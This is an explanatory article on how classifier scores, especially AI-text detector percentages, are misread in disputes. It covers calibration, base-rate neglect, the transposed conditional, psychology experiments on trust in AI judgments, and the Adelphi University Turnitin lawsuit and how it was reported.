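# How people misread AI classifier scores in public disputes

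## What a classifier's percentage can mean

A classifier is software that sorts items into classes, such as essays into "AI-written" and "human-written", online comments into "toxic" and "not toxic", or defendants into bands of risk. Most classifiers also give each item a numerical score, which people who didn't build the software often use as evidence. Universities have used AI-detector percentages in misconduct hearings, readers have posted them to accuse novelists of using AI, and judges have seen risk scores out of ten in the files of people they were about to sentence.

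Some people treat a high classifier score as proof, while others, having heard that classifiers make mistakes, dismiss a strong result as uninformative. Avoiding both errors takes some knowledge of how the score is produced and a little arithmetic.

### From an item to a flag

Take an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) wrote a text. The detector turns an essay into numbers and runs them through a statistical model that its developers trained on texts of known origin. Out comes a single raw number, z, which can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula then squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1. In a neural network that chooses between two classes, the formula is usually the sigmoid function:

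σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw output of 0 becomes 0.50, an output of 2 becomes 0.88, and an output of 4 becomes 0.98, which the screen may show as "98% AI". Other models calculate their scores differently. A random forest, which is a collection of many decision trees, can report the share of its trees that voted for a class, as *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes. If 98 of 100 trees vote "AI", the screen also shows 98%.

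A classifier flags a document when its score passes a threshold, which people choose. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of a detector for AI-generated ideas, ran 80,000 human-written documents through its software and set the threshold so that 1% of them, or 800 documents, would be wrongly flagged. A lower threshold would catch more AI-written documents but also flag more human ones.

Moving the line cannot remove both kinds of error as long as a person and a language model could each have produced the same text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the standard formula for the smallest average error that any detector can reach when human and AI texts are equally common:

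smallest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0 when they produce any given text equally often and 1 when they never produce the same text. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible detector misjudges 5% of texts. Better software can get closer to that minimum error rate, but only more evidence, such as a longer text, can lower it.

### Six numbers that look alike

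A percentage or a score on a screen or in an advertisement can be any of at least six things.

- A class probability is the tool's estimate of the chance that the whole item belongs to a class. When the detector GPTZero displays "100% AI", the company explains, the model is confident that AI wrote the whole document. The figure is not a count of AI-written sentences.
- A share score is the portion of a document that the tool flagged. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the company's percentage this way, so 40% there means two-fifths of the text that the tool was able to assess.
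- A share of raters is a forecast of how many people would agree with the label. Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, learned from comments that several people had judged. As *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes it, a comment that six raters out of ten called toxic got the label 0.6.
- A rank within a comparison group shows where someone stands in a line of other people. COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, reports tenths of such a line. An 8 means the eighth tenth from the bottom of a group that, according to its maker Northpointe, each agency chooses. It does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime.
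- A similarity measures how alike two items are. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a face-matching service that scores a pair of photographs from 0 to 100. A pair that scores 88 is a match for a customer who sets the threshold at 80 and no match for one who sets it at 95.
- An advertised accuracy is the share of test items that the tool classified correctly, in tests that the seller usually picked. The company Workado claimed over 98% for its AI-text detector. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice from the US consumer-protection agency, puts the figure at around 53% for AI-generated text that was not academic, which is the sort Workado's customers submitted.

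Class probabilities and share scores are easy to confuse because both can appear beside the words "AI-generated" on the same kind of report. In *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post on GPTZero's site, Adam points out that "50%" on an older style of display could mean either that there was a 50% chance AI wrote the text or that AI wrote half of it. GPTZero responded by splitting its result into three classes. Its guide *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* shows a human-written article polished by ChatGPT that scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. A reader who takes the 4% as a share would conclude that AI wrote one sentence in 25, when the scores mean that "mixed" is the most likely class. If every second paragraph of an essay were pasted from a chatbot, a tool that reports shares might give it about 50% and a tool that reports class probabilities might give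 it "95% mixed", and the two results would be consistent.

### Calibration

A class probability is useful as a probability only if it matches how often the tool is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual test: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A tool that passes this test at every level of confidence is calibrated. In symbols:

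P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A sigmoid function guarantees a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability once it has a percent sign. It does not guarantee that the number is calibrated, meaning that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image-recognition network of a 1998 design with a modern one 110 layers deep. They sorted each network's predictions into bins by confidence and checked what share of each bin was right. The small network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

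"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" offers training as a possible explanation for overconfident scores, without claiming to prove the cause. Developers train a neural network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Once the network gets almost every training example right, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 on an answer that was already right cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The high confidence carries over to new examples, where the network is sometimes wrong. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

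A classifier's percentages can be corrected in a separate step after training. Guo and colleagues found that dividing every raw output by a single number, fitted on examples held back from training, worked well on most of their datasets. If that number were 2, a raw output of 4 would become 2. This adjustment alone would lower the displayed score from 98% to 88%, without changing the order of the essays from least to most suspicious.

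Large networks are not always overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated. Someone therefore has to measure calibration for each tool. Adam describes a calibration step in GPTZero's software and concedes that perfect calibration is nearly impossible. The company now attaches error rates to its wording, from under 2% for "highly confident" to 14% or more for "uncertain". Adam stresses that such error rates are averages, and that they are higher or lower for some combinations of tone, length and subject.

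### What a flag is worth

The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that a classifier wrongly flags as AI-written. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written essays that it correctly flags. The base rate is the share of AI-written essays among all the essays being checked. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged essays that are AI-written. A disciplinary panel needs the positive predictive value, but a seller can't give one figure that holds for every group of essays, because the value depends on the base rate.

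Counting is the easiest way to find the chance that AI wrote a flagged essay. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, using a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 9 of the 900 human-written ones. AI wrote 90 of those 99 flagged essays, or 91%.

The tool can stay the same while the answer changes a great deal:

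| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Of these, flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |

Judging a flag without considering what share of the texts AI wrote is base-rate neglect. Schnell's example uses a weaker detector, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Its flags are right about 16% of the time when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% of the time when AI wrote half.

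The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the check, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 90 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are 10 chances in 11, which is again 91%. The flag raises the probability from 10% to 91%, which is too large a change for a student to dismiss because "detectors make mistakes," but it isn't proof, because there is still a 9% chance that the flag is wrong.

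Odds also show how a calibrated score changes in a new setting. Suppose a developer calibrated a tool on equal numbers of human and AI texts, and an essay scores 98%. The odds that AI wrote it are 49 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, that ratio comes entirely from the evidence in the text. At the university above, where the prior odds are 1 to 9, the same essay has odds of 49 to 9, or an 84% chance of being AI-written. If AI wrote only one essay in 100, the chance is 33%.

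Accuracy, which sellers like to advertise, doesn't show most of this. The detector correctly classifies 90 AI-written and 891 human-written essays out of the 1,000, so it is 98.1% accurate. Software that labeled every essay "human" would be 90% accurate.

### The transposed conditional

The most common mistake with these figures is to confuse the share of human-written essays that were flagged with the share of flagged essays that were human-written. In the example, the first is 1% (9 of 900) and the second is 9% (9 of 99). A dean who hears "1% false positive rate" and concludes that a flagged student is 99% likely to have used AI makes this mistake. Statisticians call it the transposed conditional because it treats P(flag | human) as P(human | flag).

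For this detector, the dean's 99% would be correct only if AI had written a little over half of the essays. The mistake is hard to notice on an evenly split test collection because the two figures are nearly equal there. Someone may also make the reverse mistake, learning that 9% of the flags were wrong and announcing that the tool flags 9% of honest students, when it flags 1% of them.

### How far a false positive rate travels

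These calculations assume a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate depends on both the tool and the kind of text. The cleanest way to measure it is on texts that no chatbot could have written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release, so nearly every flag was an error. Both detectors made very few errors when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted lower-confidence results. An accuser who treats any "mixed" result as a hit therefore cannot rely on the low rate for "AI".

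A detector's false positive rate also depends on the length of the text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and applied it to passages of 10 tokens. The rate rose to 29% for one detector, Binoculars, and fell to 1% for a simpler method. On web pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found false positive rates above the 1% that the thresholds produced on benchmark text. The errors were concentrated on particular sites, possibly because the page templates triggered the detector.

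The writer's background can have the same effect. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them on average. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure dropped to 11.6%, so the essays looked more human to the detectors after AI had edited them. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found that they separated human from AI writing almost perfectly, without disadvantaging non-native writers. Liang's result is weak evidence about detectors in 2026, but the two studies show that an error rate measured on one population is a guess about another. If the false positive rate at the university above were 5%, the detector would flag 45 human-written essays alongside the 90 AI-written ones,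 and a third of its flags would be wrong.

### Why this person was checked

The base rate of 10% described a pile of essays about which nobody knew anything else. What is known about a particular student changes the prior odds. If the software flagged the student in a routine scan of everybody, the flag raises the odds of AI use from 1:9 to 10:1, as before. If the teacher had already found two invented references and thought AI use about as likely as not, the flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 90:1. If the student can show three weeks of saved drafts, making the prior odds more like 1:99, the same flag leaves the odds close to even.

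The multiplication works only if the earlier suspicion and the flag rest on different evidence. Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was. A teacher who became suspicious because the prose seemed smooth and formulaic may have noticed the same thing the detector responds to, in which case multiplying would count that evidence twice.

Searching for someone to accuse makes a false accusation more likely. A critic who runs 100 passages by one honest author through a detector with a 1% false positive rate has about a 63% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent, and can then publish only the flagged passage. Face searches have the same problem. AWS cites a laboratory test in which the software wrongly matched about 1.2 of every million pairs of different faces in the worst-scoring demographic group. At that rate, a search through a million strangers would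 turn up about one wrong match.

Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct. Schnell separates four claims: that the text resembles machine writing, that a machine produced it, that this person used the machine, and that doing so broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a course allows grammar software and a student uses it to smooth every sentence, a detector may correctly flag the essay even though the student broke no rule.

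## How people read test results and AI confidence in experiments

Psychologists were studying base-rate neglect decades before AI detectors went on sale. In the classic experiments, they gave people a base rate and some imperfect evidence and asked for a probability. A disciplinary panel reviewing a flagged essay has much the same task, but without being given the base rate.

### Engineers, cabs and Harvard doctors

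In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 men. One group heard that 30 of the men were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. Participants then read five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. Someone who would answer 50% in the first group should answer about 84% in the second, because the odds of drawing an engineer are more than five times higher. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

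One description was deliberately uninformative. It portrayed a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which fits an engineer as well as a lawyer. The typical answer was 50% in both groups. When participants had no description at all, they correctly gave the base rates, 30% and 70%. They knew how to use a base rate, but they ignored it when given an uninformative description.

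Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem is closer to a detector flag. A cab has hit someone at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness names the right color 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was Blue at 80%. The correct figure is 41%, so the cab was more likely Green. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by the likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%) gives odds of 60 to 85 that it was Blue.

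Doctors and medical students made the same kind of mistake. In 1978, Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys asked 20 students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior physicians at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false positive rate. They asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease, if nothing was known about their symptoms. The correct answer is about 2%, which only 11 of the 60 people gave. The most common answer, given by 27 people, was 95%, and the average was 56%.

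That 2% assumes that the test catches every sick person, which the question doesn't state. Under that assumption, testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so 1 positive in 51 is real. A less sensitive test would make the figure even lower, so the missing assumption doesn't justify an answer of 95%. The question's wording might, because someone who takes "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false would be right to subtract 5 from 100. We can't tell from the doctors' answers how many misread the phrase and how many misjudged the probability. The dean in the previous section, who turned a 1% false positive rate into 99% certainty, could have made either mistake.

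### Neglected or underweighted

Researchers have long disputed whether people ignore base rates or only give them too little weight. Both sides can cite the engineer experiment, because the gap between 50% and 55% is far too small but isn't zero. Jonathan Koehler's 1996 literature review, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that the extent depends on how the task is set up. For example, participants gave the base rate more weight when Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let them draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar effect with the cabs. Many people take the base rate into account if they learn that Green cabs cause 85% of accidents, rather than that they make up 85% of the fleet, apparently because they see the accident figure as evidence about the drivers. Rewording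 such problems as counts of people also helps a good deal.

Underweighting is probably the better description. It also more usefully predicts that, in a dispute, a panel will use a base rate, though perhaps not fully, if somebody states it clearly and connects it to the case.

Koehler also objected that base rates outside the laboratory are often unknown or disputed. The Harvard question gave the prevalence of the disease, but a detector report does not give the share of students in a course who used AI. Two honest members of a panel might guess 5% and 40%. With the detector from the previous section (90% sensitivity, 1% false positives), those guesses lead to an 83% and a 98% chance that AI wrote a flagged essay. The two members could therefore disagree about whether to convict even though both took the base rate into account.

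### A lie detector that people seemed to resist

Answers to the medical question suggest that people will believe a positive test too readily, but experiments in which the test accuses somebody point partly the other way. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written statements were true or false with help from an AI lie detector. The detector was fictitious, so the researchers could control how accurate it was and how confident it looked.

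Each participant read ten statements about events such as an operation, a car crash or a missed deadline at work, along with a reason the writer might have had to lie. A slider showed the AI's supposed judgment, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants gave their own judgment on an identical slider below it, which started at 0. Half of them had a detector that was right 54% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 89% of the time. The researchers expected people's judgments to stay closer to the accurate detector's when it was more confident.

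Loconte and colleagues shifted the scale to run from 0 to 100 and subtracted the AI's score from the person's. When the AI called a statement a lie, people's judgments were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's score. When the AI called it true, they were 5 points closer to "lie". For statements the AI called lies, the gap widened as the AI became more confident. With the 89% detector, it grew from 8 points for the least confident verdicts to 26 for the most confident, and with the 54% detector, from 6 to 40.

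This result needs care, because the measure is distance from the AI's own score. A participant who ignored the detector and left the slider in the middle would "deviate" by about 5 points from a hesitant accusation and by about 45 from the most confident one. Extreme scores simply leave more room to disagree. Adding the average deviations to the midpoint of each confidence band gives a rough idea of where people actually put their sliders:

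| AI's confidence in its accusation | AI's score (0 = lie, 100 = true) | People's average, 54% detector | People's average, 89% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| Poorly confident | 35.5 | 51 | 47 |
| Moderately confident | 25.5 | 47 | 40 |
| Confident | 15.5 | 43 | 41 |
| Very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |

As the accurate detector grew more confident, people using it moved toward "lie" by more than 20 points in all, though less far than the detector did. A simple rule reproduces the pattern. Someone who starts at 58, slightly inclined to believe the writer, and goes halfway to whatever score the AI shows would have deviations of about 7, 11, 16, 21 and 27 points across the five bands. The real deviations were 8, 12, 15, 25 and 26. This behavior looks more like averaging, and "reject" is too strong a word for it.

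The same starting point would explain much of the difference between accusations and exonerations, because someone who leans toward belief starts further from "lie" than from "true". That lean is well documented, and psychologists call the idea that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious truth-default theory. Loconte and colleagues also cite it, along with the social consequences of a false accusation, though they treat the distrust of confident accusations as a separate effect.

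Their more specific claim, that the effect of confidence on accusations differed between the two detectors, is fragile. The researchers recruited 493 people and dropped 120, mostly for failing attention checks, which left fewer than the 454 their own calculation called for. When they put the 120 back, the three-way interaction between accuracy, confidence and type of verdict was no longer significant. They take this as a sign that attention mattered, which is reasonable because 52 of those people could not recall how accurate their detector was. But the same result could occur if the interaction was a fluke. The two simpler patterns, larger deviations from confident verdicts and from accusations, held in the full sample.

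The measurement problem does not affect the results on how well people told lies from truths. Loconte and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie, which is 0.50 for random guessing. The accurate detector alone got 0.90, while people assisted by it got 0.76, so they would have done much better by copying it. People assisted by the poor detector got 0.57 and the detector alone got 0.54, a difference that could be chance, and they were right to pay it little attention.

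Participants relied too little on a good tool, and overconfidence may be part of the cause. Those who had seen the 89% detector still rated their own performance, on average, slightly above the detector's, and those who rated themselves higher departed from its verdicts more. Two features of the experiment limit how far the finding generalizes. Participants earned nothing for being right, and their mistakes harmed no one. The researchers also assigned confidence levels at random, so hesitant verdicts were right as often as very confident ones, and giving extra weight to confident verdicts would not have helped. With a calibrated detector, more confident verdicts are right more often.

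### Asking for the accusation

Participants in that study saw the AI's verdict whether they wanted it or not. The person who starts a public dispute has usually chosen to run the detector, and that choice seems to matter a great deal. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested its effect in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, using 2,040 Americans and a real classifier trained on 1,536 statements people wrote about their weekend plans, half of which were lies.

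Each judge read one statement and called it true or false, for a bonus of £0.50 if correct. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510:

- One group judged without any algorithm.
- A second saw the algorithm's prediction automatically.
- A third could buy the prediction for £0.05.
- A fourth could ask to buy it, but always got the money back and no prediction.

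Without the algorithm, only 19% of judges accused the writer, although they had been told that half of all statements were lies. Accusing so rarely wasn't necessarily foolish, though it may look like base-rate neglect in reverse. Judges were right 46% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A person who can't tell lies from truths has the same expected bonus whether they accuse everybody or nobody, and accusing fewer people means wrongly accusing fewer honest writers.

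The judges who were shown a prediction without asking for it followed it 87% of the time when it was "true" and 40% of the time when it was "lie". Those who had bought a prediction from the same algorithm, about the same kind of statement, followed a "lie" prediction 85% of the time. The buyers don't seem to have been more inclined to accuse in general. Among judges who asked for the prediction and didn't get it, 28% accused, compared with 21% of those who never asked, a difference that may be due to chance.

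Von Schenk and colleagues infer that the roughly 70% of people who would not have asked for a prediction ignore it altogether when it appears automatically. If 30% of judges accuse at the buyers' rate of about 60% and the other 70% at the unaided rate of about 20%, the total is 32%, close to the 30% observed in the group that saw predictions automatically. But paying for a prediction may itself commit a person to using it, and the researchers acknowledge that a free tool might attract more users who comply less. Most people who paste a novel into a free detector have paid nothing, though they have chosen to seek a prediction.

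The algorithm caught 81% of lies and wrongly flagged 47% of true statements, so a "lie" verdict had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. Because half the statements were false, the verdict raised the chance of a lie from 50% to 63%. Judges had the best chance of winning the bonus if they followed it, but more than a third of those accusations would have been false. The judges had heard only that the algorithm did better than people on average. If one statement in ten had been a lie, the same verdict would have been right 16% of the time, and the judges' screens would have looked the same.

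The two experiments are therefore more consistent than their headline results suggest. People who see an accusation without asking for it give it partial weight or none, even when it is a good one, while those who sought it out tend to act on it even when it is weak. In a misconduct case, the teacher who ran the essay through a detector resembles the buyers, and a panel member who finds the score in the file is closer to the people who simply saw it. This is an analogy, and the panel member also has to consider the teacher's opinion, which neither experiment included.

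### What people think "confidence" means

Both experiments told participants what the verdict was about. But real screens usually show a number beside a word such as "confidence", and readers have to decide what the number measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who regularly used chatbots, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with labels such as "85%" and "30%".

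All eight participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed on what that meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was correct, the proportion that came from the cited source, or the level of agreement among sources. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so nobody needed to check it again. Several switched between meanings within the same interview. Most preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact, although a few objected that a percentage is vague when nobody explains where it came from.

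"85% likely to be right" describes a class probability, while "85% of it is right" describes a share score. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that the confusion arises among people who use chatbots every week or every day, looking at a plain label with no dispute to bias them. The belief that a score means somebody has already checked is probably the most harmful in a hearing, because a panel that holds it has no reason to look for drafts or ask the student about the essay.

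Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or blood-pressure medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with one of several confidence or source indicators, or with none. On average, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62, a gap of only 0.15 points. These averages pool four ways of showing confidence, including the 85% and 30% labels, and the researchers found no sign that the size of the gap depended on the format.

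The confidence number may have had less effect at first partly because readers interpreted it differently, which pulled the average in different directions. People may also have had little reason to care about a single screenshot of somebody else's question. After the researchers revealed the correct answer, trust in wrong answers fell sharply, and it fell further among people who had seen high confidence. Someone who has watched a detector score a known human text at 99% may likewise dismiss its next result, however strong.

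People can learn to use confidence scores when they see how often the scores are right. In an experiment by Behzad and colleagues, 272 people guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and one group also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The researchers deliberately made the scores misleading in half the cases where the AI was wrong. Even so, people who saw the scores became better at judging when to trust the AI. But they had ten practice rounds and forty real ones, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. A dean or a newspaper editor sees one score about one person and may never find out whether the AI was right.

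### Teachers, students, jurors and journalists

There is little direct evidence about how people read detector scores in real disputes, and most research on these people measures something else. A direct experiment would give teachers an essay, a detector's percentage, its error rates and a base rate, then ask how likely it is that AI wrote the essay.

The evidence on teachers is mainly about their attitudes. *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools* (2025) reports that trust in the tools was the strongest predictor of thinking them fair, with a regression coefficient of 0.623. That may help explain why some teachers stop at the score, but it does not show whether a trusting teacher would read "40%" as a share or as a probability. For students, Education Week (2024) describes a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which about 10% of American teenagers said that someone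 had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. The figure was 20% among Black teenagers and 7% among white teenagers. Of those whom a teacher had wrongly flagged, 79% said that their work had also gone through detection software. These are the students' own accounts, and they do not show whether the teacher believed the software too readily or used it to confirm an existing suspicion.

Research on jurors is even less directly related to how people read classifier scores. *Hypothetical Courtroom* gave each participant one of four written mock trials of a psychopathic defendant and varied, among other things, whether the expert witness had used AI. Participants answered questions about guilt, the sentence and the expert's credibility, so the study concerns how far people trust a human who used a tool, rather than how jurors interpret a percentage from the tool itself.

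The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a more realistic test, in which 24 American journalists role-played invented breaking-news stories and decided whether to publish videos. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector that members of the research team had built. Most began with ordinary reporting, such as calling sources they knew, and turned to the detector when they got stuck or ran short of time. A few relied on it too much, especially when its result agreed with their first impression. These were only a few people in a small sample, but their behavior fits the pattern among the buyers in von Schenk's experiment. It is also a problem for anyone who treats the detector as a second opinion, because agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the journalist would have questioned a result that disagreed.

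In the closest thing to a direct test, *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025), 292 British adults viewed AI-generated and other images of a kind used in disinformation, for ten seconds each. They said whether each image was authentic and how sure they were. Then they saw a percentage from a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, for the likelihood that AI had made the image, and could change their answer. How realistic the image looked and how confident participants had been at first both predicted whether they relied on the detector to revise their judgment.

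In Farooq and de Vreese's experiment, ordinary people read a real detector's percentage for a specific image. The researchers chose the detector, Hive, because it was right about every image in the study, so participants never saw it make a confident mistake, and anyone who always followed it would have had a perfect score.

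## Adelphi University and the 100 per cent Turnitin score

In late 2024, a history professor at Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island in New York, reported a freshman whose essay had scored 100% on Turnitin's AI detector. University officials upheld the accusation, and the student sued and won. Most of the known facts come from the opinion of the state trial judge, Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, and from reporting in the newspaper Newsday, which drew on the court papers.

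### The essay and the refused appeal

Orion Newby, who has autism, enrolled at Adelphi in August 2024 and joined Bridges, a program that offers tutoring and other support to autistic students. On November 7 he handed in an essay on Christianity and Islam for a world civilizations course. He had worked on it with a Bridges tutor. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero.

Oelze and Newby met on November 20 and disagree about what Newby said. Oelze reported that Newby denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby says he mentioned only tutors' help with grammar. In a violation report filed the same day, Oelze gave the 100% score and concluded that AI had produced the essay. Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and he wrote that both showed a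 0% chance of AI authorship.

According to Newsday, Oelze told the court that he had never seen a score as high as 100%, but that he did not treat it as "conclusive proof" on its own. He was also suspicious because the essay seemed too advanced for a first-year student, with phrases such as "apostolic journeys", and cited works he hadn't assigned. An earlier piece by Newby had sounded like AI to him too.

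On December 3 Michael LaCombe, the university's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be barred from registering for classes. Adelphi called this "nondisciplinary", though a second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion. The next day Oelze emailed Newby to say he had expected LaCombe's office to reach its own decision, and advised him to object again.

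On December 5, Newby asked for an appeal. He complained that he had not had an impartial hearing or an adviser of his choice, both of which Adelphi's Student Bill of Rights promises. LaCombe refused two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the case and found that Oelze's evidence met their standards.

### What the judge decided

Newby went to court in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of institutions. A judge reviewing a private university's discipline has a narrow task, which is to ask whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. On January 28, 2026, Marber annulled both the finding against Newby and the refusal of his appeal. She gave four grounds:

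- Oelze's email of December 4 undermined "both the strength and substance" of the charge. Because the finding and the refused appeal rested on that charge, she called them "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
- Adelphi did not give Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice. The university had argued that only its academic integrity code applied, but Marber held that the broader code of conduct did too.
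- LaCombe failed to consider the results from the two other detectors, although the code of conduct requires a meaningful hearing and a decision based on the preponderance of the relevant information.
- LaCombe both made the decision and ruled on the appeal against it, which left the right to appeal without meaning.

Marber ordered Adelphi to expunge Newby's record and cancel the sanction. She did not order the refund of tuition and fees he had also sought.

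The first ground is the most debatable. In the passages Marber quotes, Oelze doesn't withdraw his accusation. He suggests that Newby remind LaCombe "that your [E]ssay was not written with AI". Newby's lawyers called this a disavowal, but it could equally be advice on what to put in an objection. The other three grounds concern procedure, and all four would apply just as well if Newby had copied the essay from a chatbot. Marber did not decide whether he had, or whether Turnitin is reliable. Newby called the software "not sufficiently accurate" in his lawsuit, while Adelphi called it "reliable, accurate and an important tool".

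*AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance for universities from the law firm Steptoe, contrasts Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a doctoral student sued University of Minnesota officials after the university expelled him for allegedly using AI in an exam. The professor relied on the student's writing style and on ideas the course had not covered, rather than on a detector. The federal court dismissed the suit in October 2025 because the student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal.

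### How news outlets reported the ruling

Many reports turned the procedural ruling into a finding about who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* opens by saying a court found that Newby did not use AI to cheat, and adds that he proved the work was his. Kovac (2026), *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor*, a report for the station News12, says the judge "exonerated" him. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, on the site LongIsland.com, describes him as "cleared of wrongdoing".

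Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) goes further and attributes to the judge a finding that the allegations were "completely false". The phrase comes from Newby's reply to Adelphi, and Newsday, which Plagiarism Today cites, correctly quoted it as his description of the accusation. The article then argues that the court stepped in because the dispute was about a simple fact, whether Newby used AI, but Marber did not decide that question.

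The law firm LCW stated the ruling in its headline, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (LCW, 2026), which also gives the reason as a lack of fair process.

Nobody has publicly established whether Turnitin's score of 100% was right, but readers who mistakenly believe the court ruled that Newby wrote the essay will see the case as a confirmed and striking false positive. The ruling is almost no evidence about who wrote the essay, because the judge could have written the same opinion about a student who had used AI. The lack of evidence doesn't count against Newby, who has denied using AI from the start.

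### What Turnitin's 100% measures

The court did not assess the score, so its value is still an open question. Turnitin's percentage is a share score, not a probability. Turnitin (2024) explains the calculation in a white paper dated three months before Newby handed in his work. The software slides a window of about five to ten sentences through the document, one sentence at a time. A neural network gives each window a number between 0 and 1, where a number near 1 means the passage strongly resembles AI writing. Each sentence then gets a weighted average of the numbers for all the windows that contain it. If the average is above a threshold, the software counts the sentence as AI-written.

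The percentage covers only "qualifying text", which Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines as prose sentences in paragraphs, as opposed to lists, tables, poetry or code. A score of 100% therefore means that every qualifying sentence scored above the threshold for being flagged as AI-generated. It doesn't measure how far above the threshold any of them scored.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and two essays each have 30 sentences of equal length. In the first, every sentence averages 0.65, so the report shows 100%. In the second, 24 sentences average 0.99 and six average 0.50, so the report shows only 80%, even though this essay looks much more like AI writing.

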